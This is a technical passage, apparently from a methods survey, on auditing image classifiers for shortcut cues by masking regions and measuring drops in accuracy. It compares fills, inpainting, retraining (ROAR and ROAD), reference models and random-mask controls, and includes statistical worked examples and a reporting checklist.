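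Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the masked image, and $\text{Class}(f(x))$ is the predicted class for $x$. The problem is convex, so ordinary gradient descent finds the best linear correction. With $m$ classes there are $m^2 + m$ parameters to fit, which is 6 for two classes but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000. The correction can overfit with that many parameters, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest regularisation or a diagonal $W$.

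The table gives $D$ for a vision transformer on the CheXpert chest X-rays, averaged over masks of different sizes.

| Treatment | Divergence $D$ |
|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.170 |
| Mean-colour patches | 0.097 |
| Transformer modified to ignore the deleted patches | 0.150 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.027 |
| Linear correction of the outputs | 0.009 |

The modified transformer follows Jain and colleagues' approach, but it barely helped here, so their ImageNet results may not carry over to X-rays. The correction beat retraining on CheXpert, but retraining did best on brain scans, with a divergence of 0.0007. The comparison also gave the correction an advantage, because Sridhar and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each masking rate. A single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

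For an audit, a low $D$ is not enough, because the correction can also hide real reliance on a cue. Its target is the clean prediction, which may itself depend on a shortcut. Suppose every tumour scan carries a hospital tag, no healthy scan does, and the classifier's margin for "tumour" is

$$\text{margin} = 1 \times \text{lesion} + 3 \times \text{tag} - 2$$

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A positive margin means "tumour".

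| | Tumour scans | Healthy scans | Accuracy (equal numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2 | −2 | 100% |
| Tag deleted | −1 | −2 | 50% |
| Tag deleted, 1.5 added to the margin | +0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |

Without the correction, Δ is 50 points, which is correct because the classifier can't detect tumours without the tag. Adding a constant of 1.5 reduces Δ to zero. Even $D$ is misleading, because every prediction becomes "healthy" and $D$ rises to 0.69, although this example contains no missingness bias.

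The risk depends on which masks the investigator uses to fit the correction. Masks that always cover the tag produce the failure above. Random masks covering 5% of the image rarely cover the tag, so a correction fitted to them mostly reflects the classifier's reaction to black patches. Random masks covering most of the image would usually hide the tag too. An investigator who uses the correction should therefore fit it on small random masks, freeze it, apply it to the deletion mask, and report Δ both with and without it. If the two values differ widely, neither is reliable alone.

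### Comparing the fills

| Fill | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All content | The mask's outline | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Mean colour of the dataset | All content | The mask's outline | A flat patch, usually greyish |
| Blur | Text and fine texture | Colour, brightness and coarse shapes | An out-of-focus area |
| Random noise | All content | The mask's outline | Speckle |
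| The region's own pixels, shuffled | Letters and shapes | The exact colours, in the same amounts | Speckle in those colours |
| The same region from another image | Content specific to this image | Anything the two images share | Mismatched content and seams |
| Inpainting | Content that the surroundings do not predict | Anything the generator can infer | New, plausible content |

Black is the most common choice and often a poor one, because black can itself be a cue. If a melanoma classifier relies on the dark corners of skin photographs, blacking out a dark corner changes almost nothing, so Δ would be near zero. Blacking out a bright corner could add the cue that the investigator wants to remove. Brain scans raise the same problem, since the area around the head is already black. Innani and colleagues note that a solid-coloured square in a microscope image of tissue looks unlike any real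 tissue and distorts the attribution.

The fill can also depend on when the code sets pixels to zero. Most pipelines subtract the dataset's mean colour from an image before classifying it. Setting pixels to zero before that step makes them black, but doing so afterwards gives them the mean colour.

Filling deleted pixels with the mean colour often works no better than filling them with black, though the mean colour looks less extreme. Jain and colleagues tried the mean colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, and the results for ResNet-50 closely matched those for black. Sridhar and colleagues found that replacement fills helped on some datasets but not on others.

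Blurring caused less bias in Jain and colleagues' tests, partly because it deletes less. They could still roughly identify the class of photographs they had blurred completely. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that classifiers recognised photographs with the main object blurred or greyed out about three times as well as those with the object inpainted. Blur is therefore a weak test for coloured cues. It would make the letters on a tag illegible, but it would turn Gu and Shi's magenta square into a pink smudge that the network might still detect.

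Shuffling a region's pixels keeps every colour but destroys their arrangement. If shuffling a tag lowers accuracy as much as blacking it out, the classifier probably relies on the tag's shape or text. If only blacking it out lowers accuracy, the classifier more likely relies on the tag's colour, though the black square itself could be causing the drop.

Taking the same region from another image has a clear mathematical meaning. If $S$ is the set of pixels kept, Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal from a conditional replacement:

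$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The marginal version fills the gap with pixels from randomly chosen images, regardless of the surroundings, and averages the scores. The conditional version averages only over images that match the visible part. The two agree if the pixels are independent of each other, which they never are in photographs. It also matters which images the replacement pixels come from. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag in the same corner, filling that corner from a random horse picture puts a tag back about one time in five. Using images from other classes would mostly avoid this.

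No fill is neutral, so investigators should repeat the measurement with several.

### When a generator paints the shortcut back

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with content that fits the rest of the picture, which comes close to the conditional replacement. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that masks and blurs tend to produce images unlike the training data, while inpainted images stay close to it. The paper also describes medical studies that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue.

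However, healthy tissue is itself evidence that the patient is healthy. A drop in the "tumour" score after such a replacement therefore reflects both the loss of the lesion and the added evidence against a tumour.

The more serious problem for finding shortcuts is that a generator restores whatever it can predict. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a photograph in which the mask covered three rose hips. The inpainting model LaMa painted them back in from small traces left at the mask's border. Expanding the mask by a few pixels hid the traces, and LaMa then painted background.

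Expanding the mask doesn't stop a generator from repainting the cue when the rest of the picture predicts it. *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting* (2026) uses this tendency to predict from context to find unusual features. Where the inpainted area differs strongly from the original, the original was unusual for its region or category. A shortcut, by contrast, is common in its class, so a generator trained on X-rays that nearly always have a metal token in one corner may well paint a token there. If the true Δ is 10 points and the generator restores the token in 60% of images, the measured Δ will be only about 4 points.

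This error is easy to catch by looking at the filled images. It is also less likely with a generator trained on images that lack the cue, such as X-rays from a different hospital. When the cue is unknown, the investigator can at least use a generator that was not trained on the audited classifier's training data.

Some generators also alter pixels outside the mask. Latent diffusion models compress the image, fill the gap in the compressed version and then decode the whole picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of one such model without inpainting, and the errors closely resembled the background changes seen after inpainting. The errors were largest where the image had fine detail (a correlation of 0.941). If a classifier responds to faint compression traces, Δ could therefore come from damage far from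 the deleted region. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask avoids this but can leave a visible seam.

### Retraining after deletion

Another approach is to make the fill familiar. In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained new networks on images with deleted pixels. The procedure is:

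1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

The main result came from random deletion on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on clean images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the same network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The deletion had therefore left most of the information about the class in place, and the Δ of 76 points was a poor measure of how much had been removed.

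"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also used ROAR to rank attribution maps. Deleting the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, another gradient method, lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy no more than deleting random pixels. Accuracy fell far more with two methods that use noisy copies of the image, one averaging the squared gradients over the copies and the other taking the variance of the gradients.

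But ROAR can't replace Δ in an audit, because it evaluates a different network. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a source tag, and an investigator deletes all the tags and retrains. The new network learns the shape of a horse and scores just as well, even though the original classifier can't recognise horses without the tag. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the maps, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features of the dataset.

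A test by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. They made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and added noise that all 16 shared. Deleting the 12 uninformative features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, but had no effect when the model was retrained after the deletion. The drop without retraining correctly showed that the original model depended on those 12 features, because a least-squares model uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Retraining hid this dependence. Hooker and colleagues consider the drop misleading, which it is for judging which features are informative.

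Jain and colleagues used a simpler retraining method, blacking out a random half of the patches during training. This greatly reduced ResNet-50's missingness bias and made good LIME maps distinguishable from random ones. The method suits a team that is still building a classifier and wants to audit it later. If a finished classifier is retrained this way, the audit examines a different model, which may rely less on a single tag because it was trained with missing patches.

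### When the mask's shape reveals the class

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new network can learn to predict the class from which pixels were deleted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good attribution map selects the object. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained network can still score 100%.

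They then tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, as black-and-white images with no pixels from the photographs. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Information theory separates the two sources. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image, then

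$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the filled image contains about the class, which limits how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information the surviving pixels add once the mask is known, and $I(M;C)$ is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. With a flat fill, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the leak from $I(M;C)$.

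Class deletion maps are the extreme case of masks revealing the class. If each class has its own mask, a retrained network can predict the class from the position of the deleted region alone, so an investigator who retrains should apply the same mask to all classes. A classifier that has not been retrained has not learned the masks, but a dog-shaped black region still shows the outline of a dog, whereas a plain rectangle reveals less about the object's shape.

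Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that hides the mask. It sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If the direct neighbours of a single deleted pixel all have the value 120 and the diagonal ones 90, the pixel gets two thirds of 120 plus one third of 90, which is 110. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations for all the missing pixels are solved together. A little random noise is then added to make the pattern of filled pixels harder to detect. This fill is called noisy linear imputation, and its use without retraining is called ROAD, for "remove and debias".

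To test a method of replacing deleted pixels, one study ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by deleting the most relevant pixels first and then by deleting the least relevant first. A sound test should give similar rankings both times.

| Rank correlation | Mean-colour fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
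| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original classifier, which is what an audit needs. However, the correlations compare rankings of methods and not the sizes of the drops, so they don't show that a particular Δ is accurate. If the mask misses the edge of a small coloured cue, such as a magenta square, the averaging spreads the colour back into the gap. It also turns a large gap into a smooth patch, which a network could still recognise as artificial.

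Neither procedure is enough on its own to validate a map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed attribution maps in ways that could not add information about the classifier, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They attribute this to a bias toward blurry masks and found the same pattern with ROAD. A likely reason is that a smooth map selects solid areas, whose content can't be recovered from the surrounding pixels, while a grainy map selects scattered pixels whose neighbours hold almost the same information. A smooth deletion mask can therefore produce a larger Δ than a grainy one even if it contains less information about what the classifier uses.

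## Measuring reliance by deletion, with controls

For a given mask and fill, it is hard to tell how much of Δ reflects reliance on a cue, because deleting any part of an image does some damage. Gu and Shi's protocol therefore compares the audited classifier with a reference model and repeats the deletion under control conditions.

### Gu and Shi's protocol

The central quantity is the difference between two masking deltas:

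$$\text{relative reliance} = \Delta_{\text{audited}} - \Delta_{\text{reference}}$$

In Gu and Shi's study, the audited network learned an earlier task before the new one, while the reference network learned only the new task, from scratch. A positive score means that the audited network depends more on the cue, provided that the cue helps the reference network. If the cue harms the reference network, a positive score means only that it harms the audited network less. For such cases, Gu and Shi offer a second score, $|\Delta_{\text{audited}}| - |\Delta_{\text{reference}}|$, which compares the sizes of the two effects regardless of direction.

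When the cue is unknown, one proposal is to measure Δ with the budgeted occlusion mask or the class deletion map. A third option is to replace whole backgrounds or colour channels with content unrelated to the class, such as shuffled backgrounds. This method needs no map, but it tests a broad category of cues at once.

They also propose three controls against false alarms: applying the same masks to classes without the shortcut, deleting equal areas at random locations, and varying the mask's colour or using inpainting. They did not run the proxies or the controls.

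### The magenta-patch experiment

Gu and Shi used CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 32×32 pictures in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 superclasses. They trained a ResNet-18 on eight superclasses and then on four new ones. They pasted a 4×4 magenta patch into every picture from two of the new superclasses. To calculate Δ, they blacked out the patch in the test pictures. They used four random seeds.

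They compared five ways of learning the new task after the old one. The simplest is plain fine-tuning. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, and GPM restricts the directions in which the weights can change. DER++ replays stored examples, while DGR replays images from a generative model.

| Training | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch blacked out | Δ | Relative reliance |
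|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (reference) | 0.628 | 0.608 | 0.020 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | −0.095 | −0.115 |
| EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | −0.085 | −0.105 |
| GPM | 0.602 | 0.694 | −0.092 | −0.112 |
| DER++ | 0.601 | 0.676 | −0.075 | −0.095 |
| DGR | 0.381 | 0.502 | −0.121 | −0.141 |

For plain fine-tuning, Δ is 0.600 − 0.695 = −0.095. Subtracting the reference network's Δ, 0.628 − 0.608 = 0.020, gives −0.115. The reference network did slightly better with the patch, while the other five did worse. Gu and Shi conclude that the patch distracted those five rather than serving as a shortcut.

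This result is surprising because every training picture in the two superclasses had the patch, but the design makes it hard to explain. Both superclasses had the same patch, so the classifier could use it to narrow four answers to two but not to choose between them. The comparison also used a black square instead of the original pixels, and the square itself may have affected the predictions. The patch was planted, so the unpatched pictures were available and would have made a cleaner comparison.

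Four seeds are also too few to determine the sign of the reference network's Δ. If the two accuracies vary independently between seeds, the 95% interval for its Δ of 0.020 runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. The relative score for plain fine-tuning is more certain, with an interval from about −0.16 to −0.07.

The paper's text and table disagree on the performance deficit, which is the reference network's final accuracy on patched pictures minus the other network's. The table gives deficits of 0.022 to 0.028 for four methods and 0.247 for DGR. One passage of the text gives 0.107 for DGR and an average of −0.11 for the continual learners, which would mean that they were more accurate than the reference network. The accuracies above support the table, since 0.628 − 0.600 = 0.028.

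### Selecting and measuring on different images

Part of the drop in accuracy after deleting the most influential pixels can be due to chance. Suppose an image has 49 regions, deleting any one of them truly lowers accuracy by 1 point, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the 49 measured drops will average about 3.2 points. On new images, deleting the same region will lower accuracy by about 1 point.

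Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it, so the noise that influenced the choice also inflates the result. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that reusing data is not always an error. It becomes one when the selection and the test depend on the same noise, as a map of output drops and a measured drop in accuracy clearly do.

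Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, describe an attribution map that marked a region in a brain scan that contained no tumour. They compared the region's brightness with that of the same region in a healthy reference scan. An ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00, which suggests a real difference. They then calculated how often chance would produce such a large difference among scans for which the network would have selected the same region, and the p-value rose to 0.43. Their correction needs a known noise distribution and tests pixel values, so it does not carry over directly to Δ.

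For a class deletion map, the split into two sets of images avoids this bias, and Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend the same remedy. The bias is harder to avoid in an occluder sweep because each image supplies its own mask. The investigator can run the sweep with one fill and measure Δ with another, so that a quirk of one fill doesn't affect both the choice of mask and the measurement. They can also repeat the procedure on a reference model, so that selection biases both models' results in the same way.

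Discarding images after seeing their drops causes the same bias. In *Inference Dynamics*, a study of how a cue's influence spreads through a network's layers, Wang and Lu (2026) kept only images in which removing the cue lowered the class logit by at least a set amount. This suited their purpose, since they needed cues that affected the output. In an audit, the average drop over such images would overstate reliance. They also excluded images in which the removal failed, altered other content or left conspicuous editing marks. This second filter is worth copying because an investigator can apply it before looking at the classifier's output.

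New images remove only the part of the drop that comes from chance, not the part that comes from losing legitimate evidence.

### Whether two models should share a mask

Subtracting a reference model's Δ from the audited model's could help separate a shortcut from legitimate evidence. With a known patch, deletion removes the same 16 pixels from both models' inputs. With an unknown cue, each model has its own map, and Gu and Shi do not specify which model's map should determine the mask. Suppose the audited model relies on a source tag and the reference model relies on the horse's head. The difference can then be positive with the audited model's mask and negative with the reference model's.

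| Deleted area | Δ, audited model | Δ, reference model | Relative reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (audited model's mask) | 30 points | 1 point | +29 |
| Horse's head (reference model's mask) | 3 points | 28 points | −25 |
| Each model's own mask | 30 points | 28 points | +2 |

Using a separate mask for each model compares how much each depends on its most important area, whatever that area contains. Here, that comparison nearly hides the reliance on the tag. Applying the audited model's mask to both models reveals it, but also makes a positive score more likely. If one sound network used horses' heads and another used their legs, each would look suspicious when audited with its own mask. The investigator should therefore report all four values of Δ.

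A mask built from many classifiers does not solve the problem, because it may use most of a 5% deletion budget on evidence that the audited model does not use. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) looks for every part of an image that any classifier could use. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) warns that masks trained against a pool of classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

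*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) tests whether the smallest set of pixels that supports one model's prediction is also enough for a second model to make the same prediction. If it often is, the paper treats this as a sign that the pixels are not merely a shortcut. That conclusion is safe only if the second model has not learned the same shortcut, and two networks trained on the same tagged horse pictures could both predict "horse" from the tag alone.

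Using each model's own mask also makes Δ depend on the quality of each map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) deleted the top 5, 10 and 20% of pixels from images in WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps. A small vision transformer's confidence fell by 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, while a ResNet's fell by only 0.03 to 0.14. Because the study used a different attribution method for each model, the ResNet's smaller drop may mean that it relied on more widely spread evidence or that its map ranked the pixels badly.

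### Classes without the cue

Applying the mask to classes without the shortcut tests whether the deleted area matters for one class in particular. Choosing control classes is easy in Gu and Shi's benchmark because they decided where to put the patch, but an investigator looking for an unknown cue does not know which classes lack it.

One way to control for this is to apply each class's mask to images of every other class. If the horse mask lowers accuracy by 18 points on horses but by 8 on most other animals, the masked area contains something especially useful for recognising horses. It could be a tag or part of the horse.

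Subtracting the drop for other classes can also hide a shortcut. If a network identifies the hospital from a metal token, and tokens from different hospitals point to different diagnoses, deleting the corner that contains the token will cause drops in several classes at once. These drops will cancel even though the network relies heavily on the token. A large drop in every class is therefore a reason to inspect the deleted area.

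### Random masks

A random mask of equal area shows how much damage a deletion does regardless of what it hides. Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend that a control differ from the real intervention only in the factor under test. For deletion, this means using the same fill and shape and changing only the location, so scattered single pixels are a poor control for one solid square.

The simplest control is to move the actual mask to random positions. Some of these will fall on blank background, where deletion usually has little effect, so an ordinary mask over the object can seem unusually important by comparison. If the investigator can locate the object, it helps to report results separately for random masks that fall on it and those that don't.

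Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, put this kind of control into practice with heart ultrasound videos. Their networks estimated the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and subtracted the effect of replacing an equal area:

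$$u = |y_{\text{ventricle replaced}} - y_0| - |y_{\text{control replaced}} - y_0|$$

Here $y_0$ is the prediction for the original video. On average, replacing the ventricle changed a convolutional network's prediction 6.0 times as much as replacing the control area did. For a transformer, the ratio was 2.0.

Han and Kim also replaced the area that the attribution map had selected outside the ventricle. In 20 of 600 videos for the transformer and 60 of 1,255 for the convolutional network, that area affected the prediction and the ventricle did not. They treat these cases as a check on their annotations, but someone searching for a shortcut would start with these cases.

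Each value of $u$ depends on the random choice of pixels and control area. Han and Kim therefore measured every case in two independent batches of three draws. If $A$ and $B$ are the batch averages, the reliability of the combined measurement is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, B)}{\text{Var}\big((A+B)/2\big)}$$

with both terms calculated across cases. It equals 1 if the batches agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The values were 0.90 to 0.98, so a handful of draws was enough in this setting.

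A repeatable result can still be misleading when cues are redundant. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two video frames that experts had outlined, the change affected the transformer no more than replacing the control area did (a ratio of 0.95). The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, and controls for random damage don't correct for this redundancy.

### Subtracting the controls: an invented example

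Suppose an investigator tests a class deletion map for horses on 500 new horse pictures and 500 pictures of other animals. The mask covers 3% of each picture. The control is the same mask moved to a random position. All the numbers are invented.

| | Horses | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pictures | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy with the horse mask | 72% | 80% |
| Accuracy with the random mask | 85% | 84% |
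| Δ, horse mask | 18 points | 8 points |
| Δ, random mask | 5 points | 4 points |
| Excess over the random mask | 13 points | 4 points |

Subtracting the excess for other animals from the excess for horses leaves 13 − 4 = 9 points, half the original Δ. In general,

$$\Delta_{\text{adjusted}} = \big(\Delta_{\text{mask}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}\big)_{\text{target}} - \big(\Delta_{\text{mask}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}\big)_{\text{control}}$$

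The accuracy on original pictures cancels out of each bracket, so the excess for horses is 85 − 72, and an interval is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier gets 80 horse pictures right with the random mask but wrong with the horse mask, and 15 the other way round. The excess is (80 − 15)/500 = 13 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the counts for other animals are 40 and 20, their excess is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The adjusted value of 9 points then has a 95% interval of about 4 to 14.

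This direct comparison is necessary even if the drop is statistically significant for horses but not for other animals. As Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, two effects can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing significantly from each other.

The subtraction assumes that the effects add up and that the other animals' pictures lack the cue. If the 4 points for those pictures also came from tags, the better estimate would be 13. The controls also can't show whether the remaining 9 points come from a tag or a horse's head.

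### Masking shortcut groups in five datasets

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with equal-area random masks. The paper extends OSCAR, the method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that compares the maps of an audited model, a reference model and a model of a suspected attribute. OSCAR produces one shortcut map for a whole dataset, while the new method produces a shortcut map and a task map for each image. The shortcut map marks regions where the audited model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the reference model explains. The task map is defined the same way, with the attribute and reference models swapped.

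Achara and colleagues then looked for patterns that recur across images. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each image's pair of maps as a mixture of eight basic patterns, which they call shortcut groups. Unlike a single average, these groups can represent a cue that appears in different places in different images.

They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 networks on five datasets with a deliberately strong link between label and attribute:

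- CelebA: blond hair, linked to gender.
- CheXpert: fluid around the lungs, linked to sex.
- Waterbirds: type of bird, linked to background.
- Camelyon17: tumour tissue, linked to the medical centre.
- ISIC2019: melanoma, linked to the source of the picture.

The test sets had equal numbers of images for each combination of label and attribute. In these sets, the groups helped to locate errors. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network. A simpler ranking, based only on how poorly each image's map agreed with the reference model, did better in nine of the ten cases. The groups are therefore mainly useful for showing where to look within an image.

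The masking test divided each image into a 16×16 grid and masked 32 of the 256 cells, or 12.5% of the area. One mask covered the cells with the highest shortcut scores and avoided the top task cells. Another covered the cells with the highest task scores and avoided the top shortcut cells. The random masks also avoided the top shortcut cells.

The table shows the results for maps based on shortcut groups, in percentage points. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst combinations of label and attribute, so a positive change means that masking widened it.

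| Images | Network | Accuracy: shortcut mask | Accuracy: task mask | Accuracy: random mask | Gap: shortcut mask | Gap: task mask | Gap: random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| CelebA | ViT | −0.8 | −12.5 | −1.8 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| CheXpert | ResNet | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| CheXpert | ViT | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
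| Waterbirds | ResNet | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Waterbirds | ViT | +1.1 | −18.5 | −2.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Camelyon17 | ViT | −3.5 | −5.1 | −3.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC2019 | ResNet | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| ISIC2019 | ViT | +0.6 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Masking the top task cells lowered accuracy more than random masking did in nine of the ten cases, so the task maps usually located evidence that the networks relied on.

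The results for the shortcut maps are much less clear. Masking the shortcut should narrow the gap, but the gap widened in seven of the ten cases, and in eight when the maps were made separately for each image. For the CheXpert ViT, the gap narrowed by 7.3 points with group maps but widened by 3.2 with image maps. For the CheXpert ResNet, the gap narrowed by 5.9 points, but random masks narrowed it by 5.7 on average, so the improvement is not evidence that the mask covered a shortcut.

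Yet these networks did rely on shortcuts. Their gaps were 24 to 42 points before masking, and balanced training reduced the gap in every case. The masks probably left much of the shortcut in place. In Waterbirds, the bird covers 13.4% of the average image, so a mask of 12.5% can hide most of a bird but at most about a seventh of the background. In Camelyon17 and ISIC2019, the source may show in the colour or texture of the whole image. Some cells also score highly on the shortcut map because the audited and attribute models both rank them lower than expected, and masking those cells should have little effect.

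The masks' shape also mattered. Achara and colleagues repeated the test on a 56×56 grid, which breaks the masked area into 4-pixel squares instead of 14-pixel squares. Random masks then lowered the Camelyon17 ResNet's accuracy by 24.2 points, up from 5.9, and the CheXpert ResNet's by 9.5, up from 1.5. The Waterbirds ResNet's drop shrank slightly, from 8.7 points to 7.7. Achara and colleagues suggest that the finer masks make the images less like the training data. A control that matches only the masked area can therefore be wrong by many points.

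They got better results by rescaling the networks' internal features. If $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the shortcut and task scores at position $i$, adjusted for overlap and scaled between 0 and 1, the feature $h_i$ becomes

$$h'_i = (1 - s_i)(1 + t_i)\,h_i$$

With group maps, this narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Part of the benefit comes from amplifying the task features, so this result does not test the shortcut maps alone. The fairest comparison uses image maps and only suppresses features. In that comparison, the real shortcut maps did better than shuffled ones in all ten cases, although some differences were small. For the CheXpert ViT, the gap narrowed by 12.7 points with the real maps and did not change with shuffled maps. The locations therefore carry information about the shortcut, even though masking the pixels often failed to show it.

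Repeating the suppression several times narrowed the ViT gaps by 6.5 to 20.3 points. The ResNet results were less consistent, and the gap on CheXpert ended 6.2 points wider than it started.

Like OSCAR, the method needs labels for a suspected attribute. Achara and colleagues suggest using other methods first to propose candidates.

### What a negative Δ can mean

Winkler and colleagues' surgical ink produced a negative Δ because it misled the classifier about harmless moles. A cue can also help on some test images and mislead on others. This is likely in a balanced test set, where the cue agrees with the label in only half of the images. Here is another invented example:

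| | Cue agrees with the label | Cue conflicts with the label | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Cue deleted | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Δ | +15 points | −19 points | −2 points |

The overall Δ of −2 suggests a trivial effect, although deleting the cue reduces the gap between the two halves from 40 points to 6. An investigator who doesn't know the cue can't divide the images this way, but can count how many predictions changed in each direction. If $a$ images go from right to wrong and $b$ go from wrong to right, then

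$$\Delta = \frac{a - b}{n}$$

With $a = b = 60$ and $n = 500$, Δ is zero even though the deletion changed whether the classifier was right for 24% of the images. Gu and Shi's score based on absolute values doesn't detect these changes either, because the absolute value of zero is zero. Reporting $a$ and $b$ for each class makes them visible.

The fill can produce a negative Δ too. If black patches push a network towards "healthy" and most of the test patients are healthy, accuracy may rise even when a mask covers nothing important. Random masks with the same fill should then also raise accuracy. A small negative Δ may also be noise.

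Some evaluations rule out negative values by using only correctly classified images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) evaluates its maps only on images that the network classifies correctly. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* repeats its comparison on the 140 of 198 images that all four of its networks classify correctly, to check that differences in accuracy don't explain the results. This restriction is reasonable for comparing maps or models, but in an audit it forces $b$ to be zero and would miss a cue like the surgical ink on misclassified moles.

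### What to report

To judge or repeat the measurement, another person needs more detail than Gu and Shi ask for:

- The construction of the mask, including the attribution method, the model that supplied the map, the images used to build it, and whether the mask is compact or scattered.
- The area of the mask as a percentage of the image, with Δ for every area tested.
- Every fill tested, with a separate Δ for each.
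- The shape and number of the random masks, and how much Δ varies between them.
- The numbers of predictions that became wrong and became right, for each class.
- An interval for each Δ and for each difference between Δ values.

The interval for Δ should measure the variation relevant to the question. Gu and Shi's spread over four seeds describes how much networks differ between training runs. A hospital auditing one finished network needs to know how much Δ would change with other patients, so it should calculate the interval by resampling patients. Several X-rays of one patient do not count as independent cases, and neither do 100 random masks on the same X-ray.

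An audit that covers many classes also needs a correction for the number of tests. With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, chance alone would flag about 50 classes. The investigator can reduce this problem by fixing the area, fill and controls in advance, and by retesting any flagged class on images not used to select it.

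## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Δ measures the effect of deleting one area. If an attribution map highlighted that area for reasons unrelated to the classifier, even a carefully controlled Δ reveals little about the cue the classifier relies on most. A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network, so researchers have devised checks in which they know beforehand whether the map should change. They designed most of these checks for gradient-based maps, and only some of the problems these checks detect also affect an occluder sweep.

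### Randomising the weights

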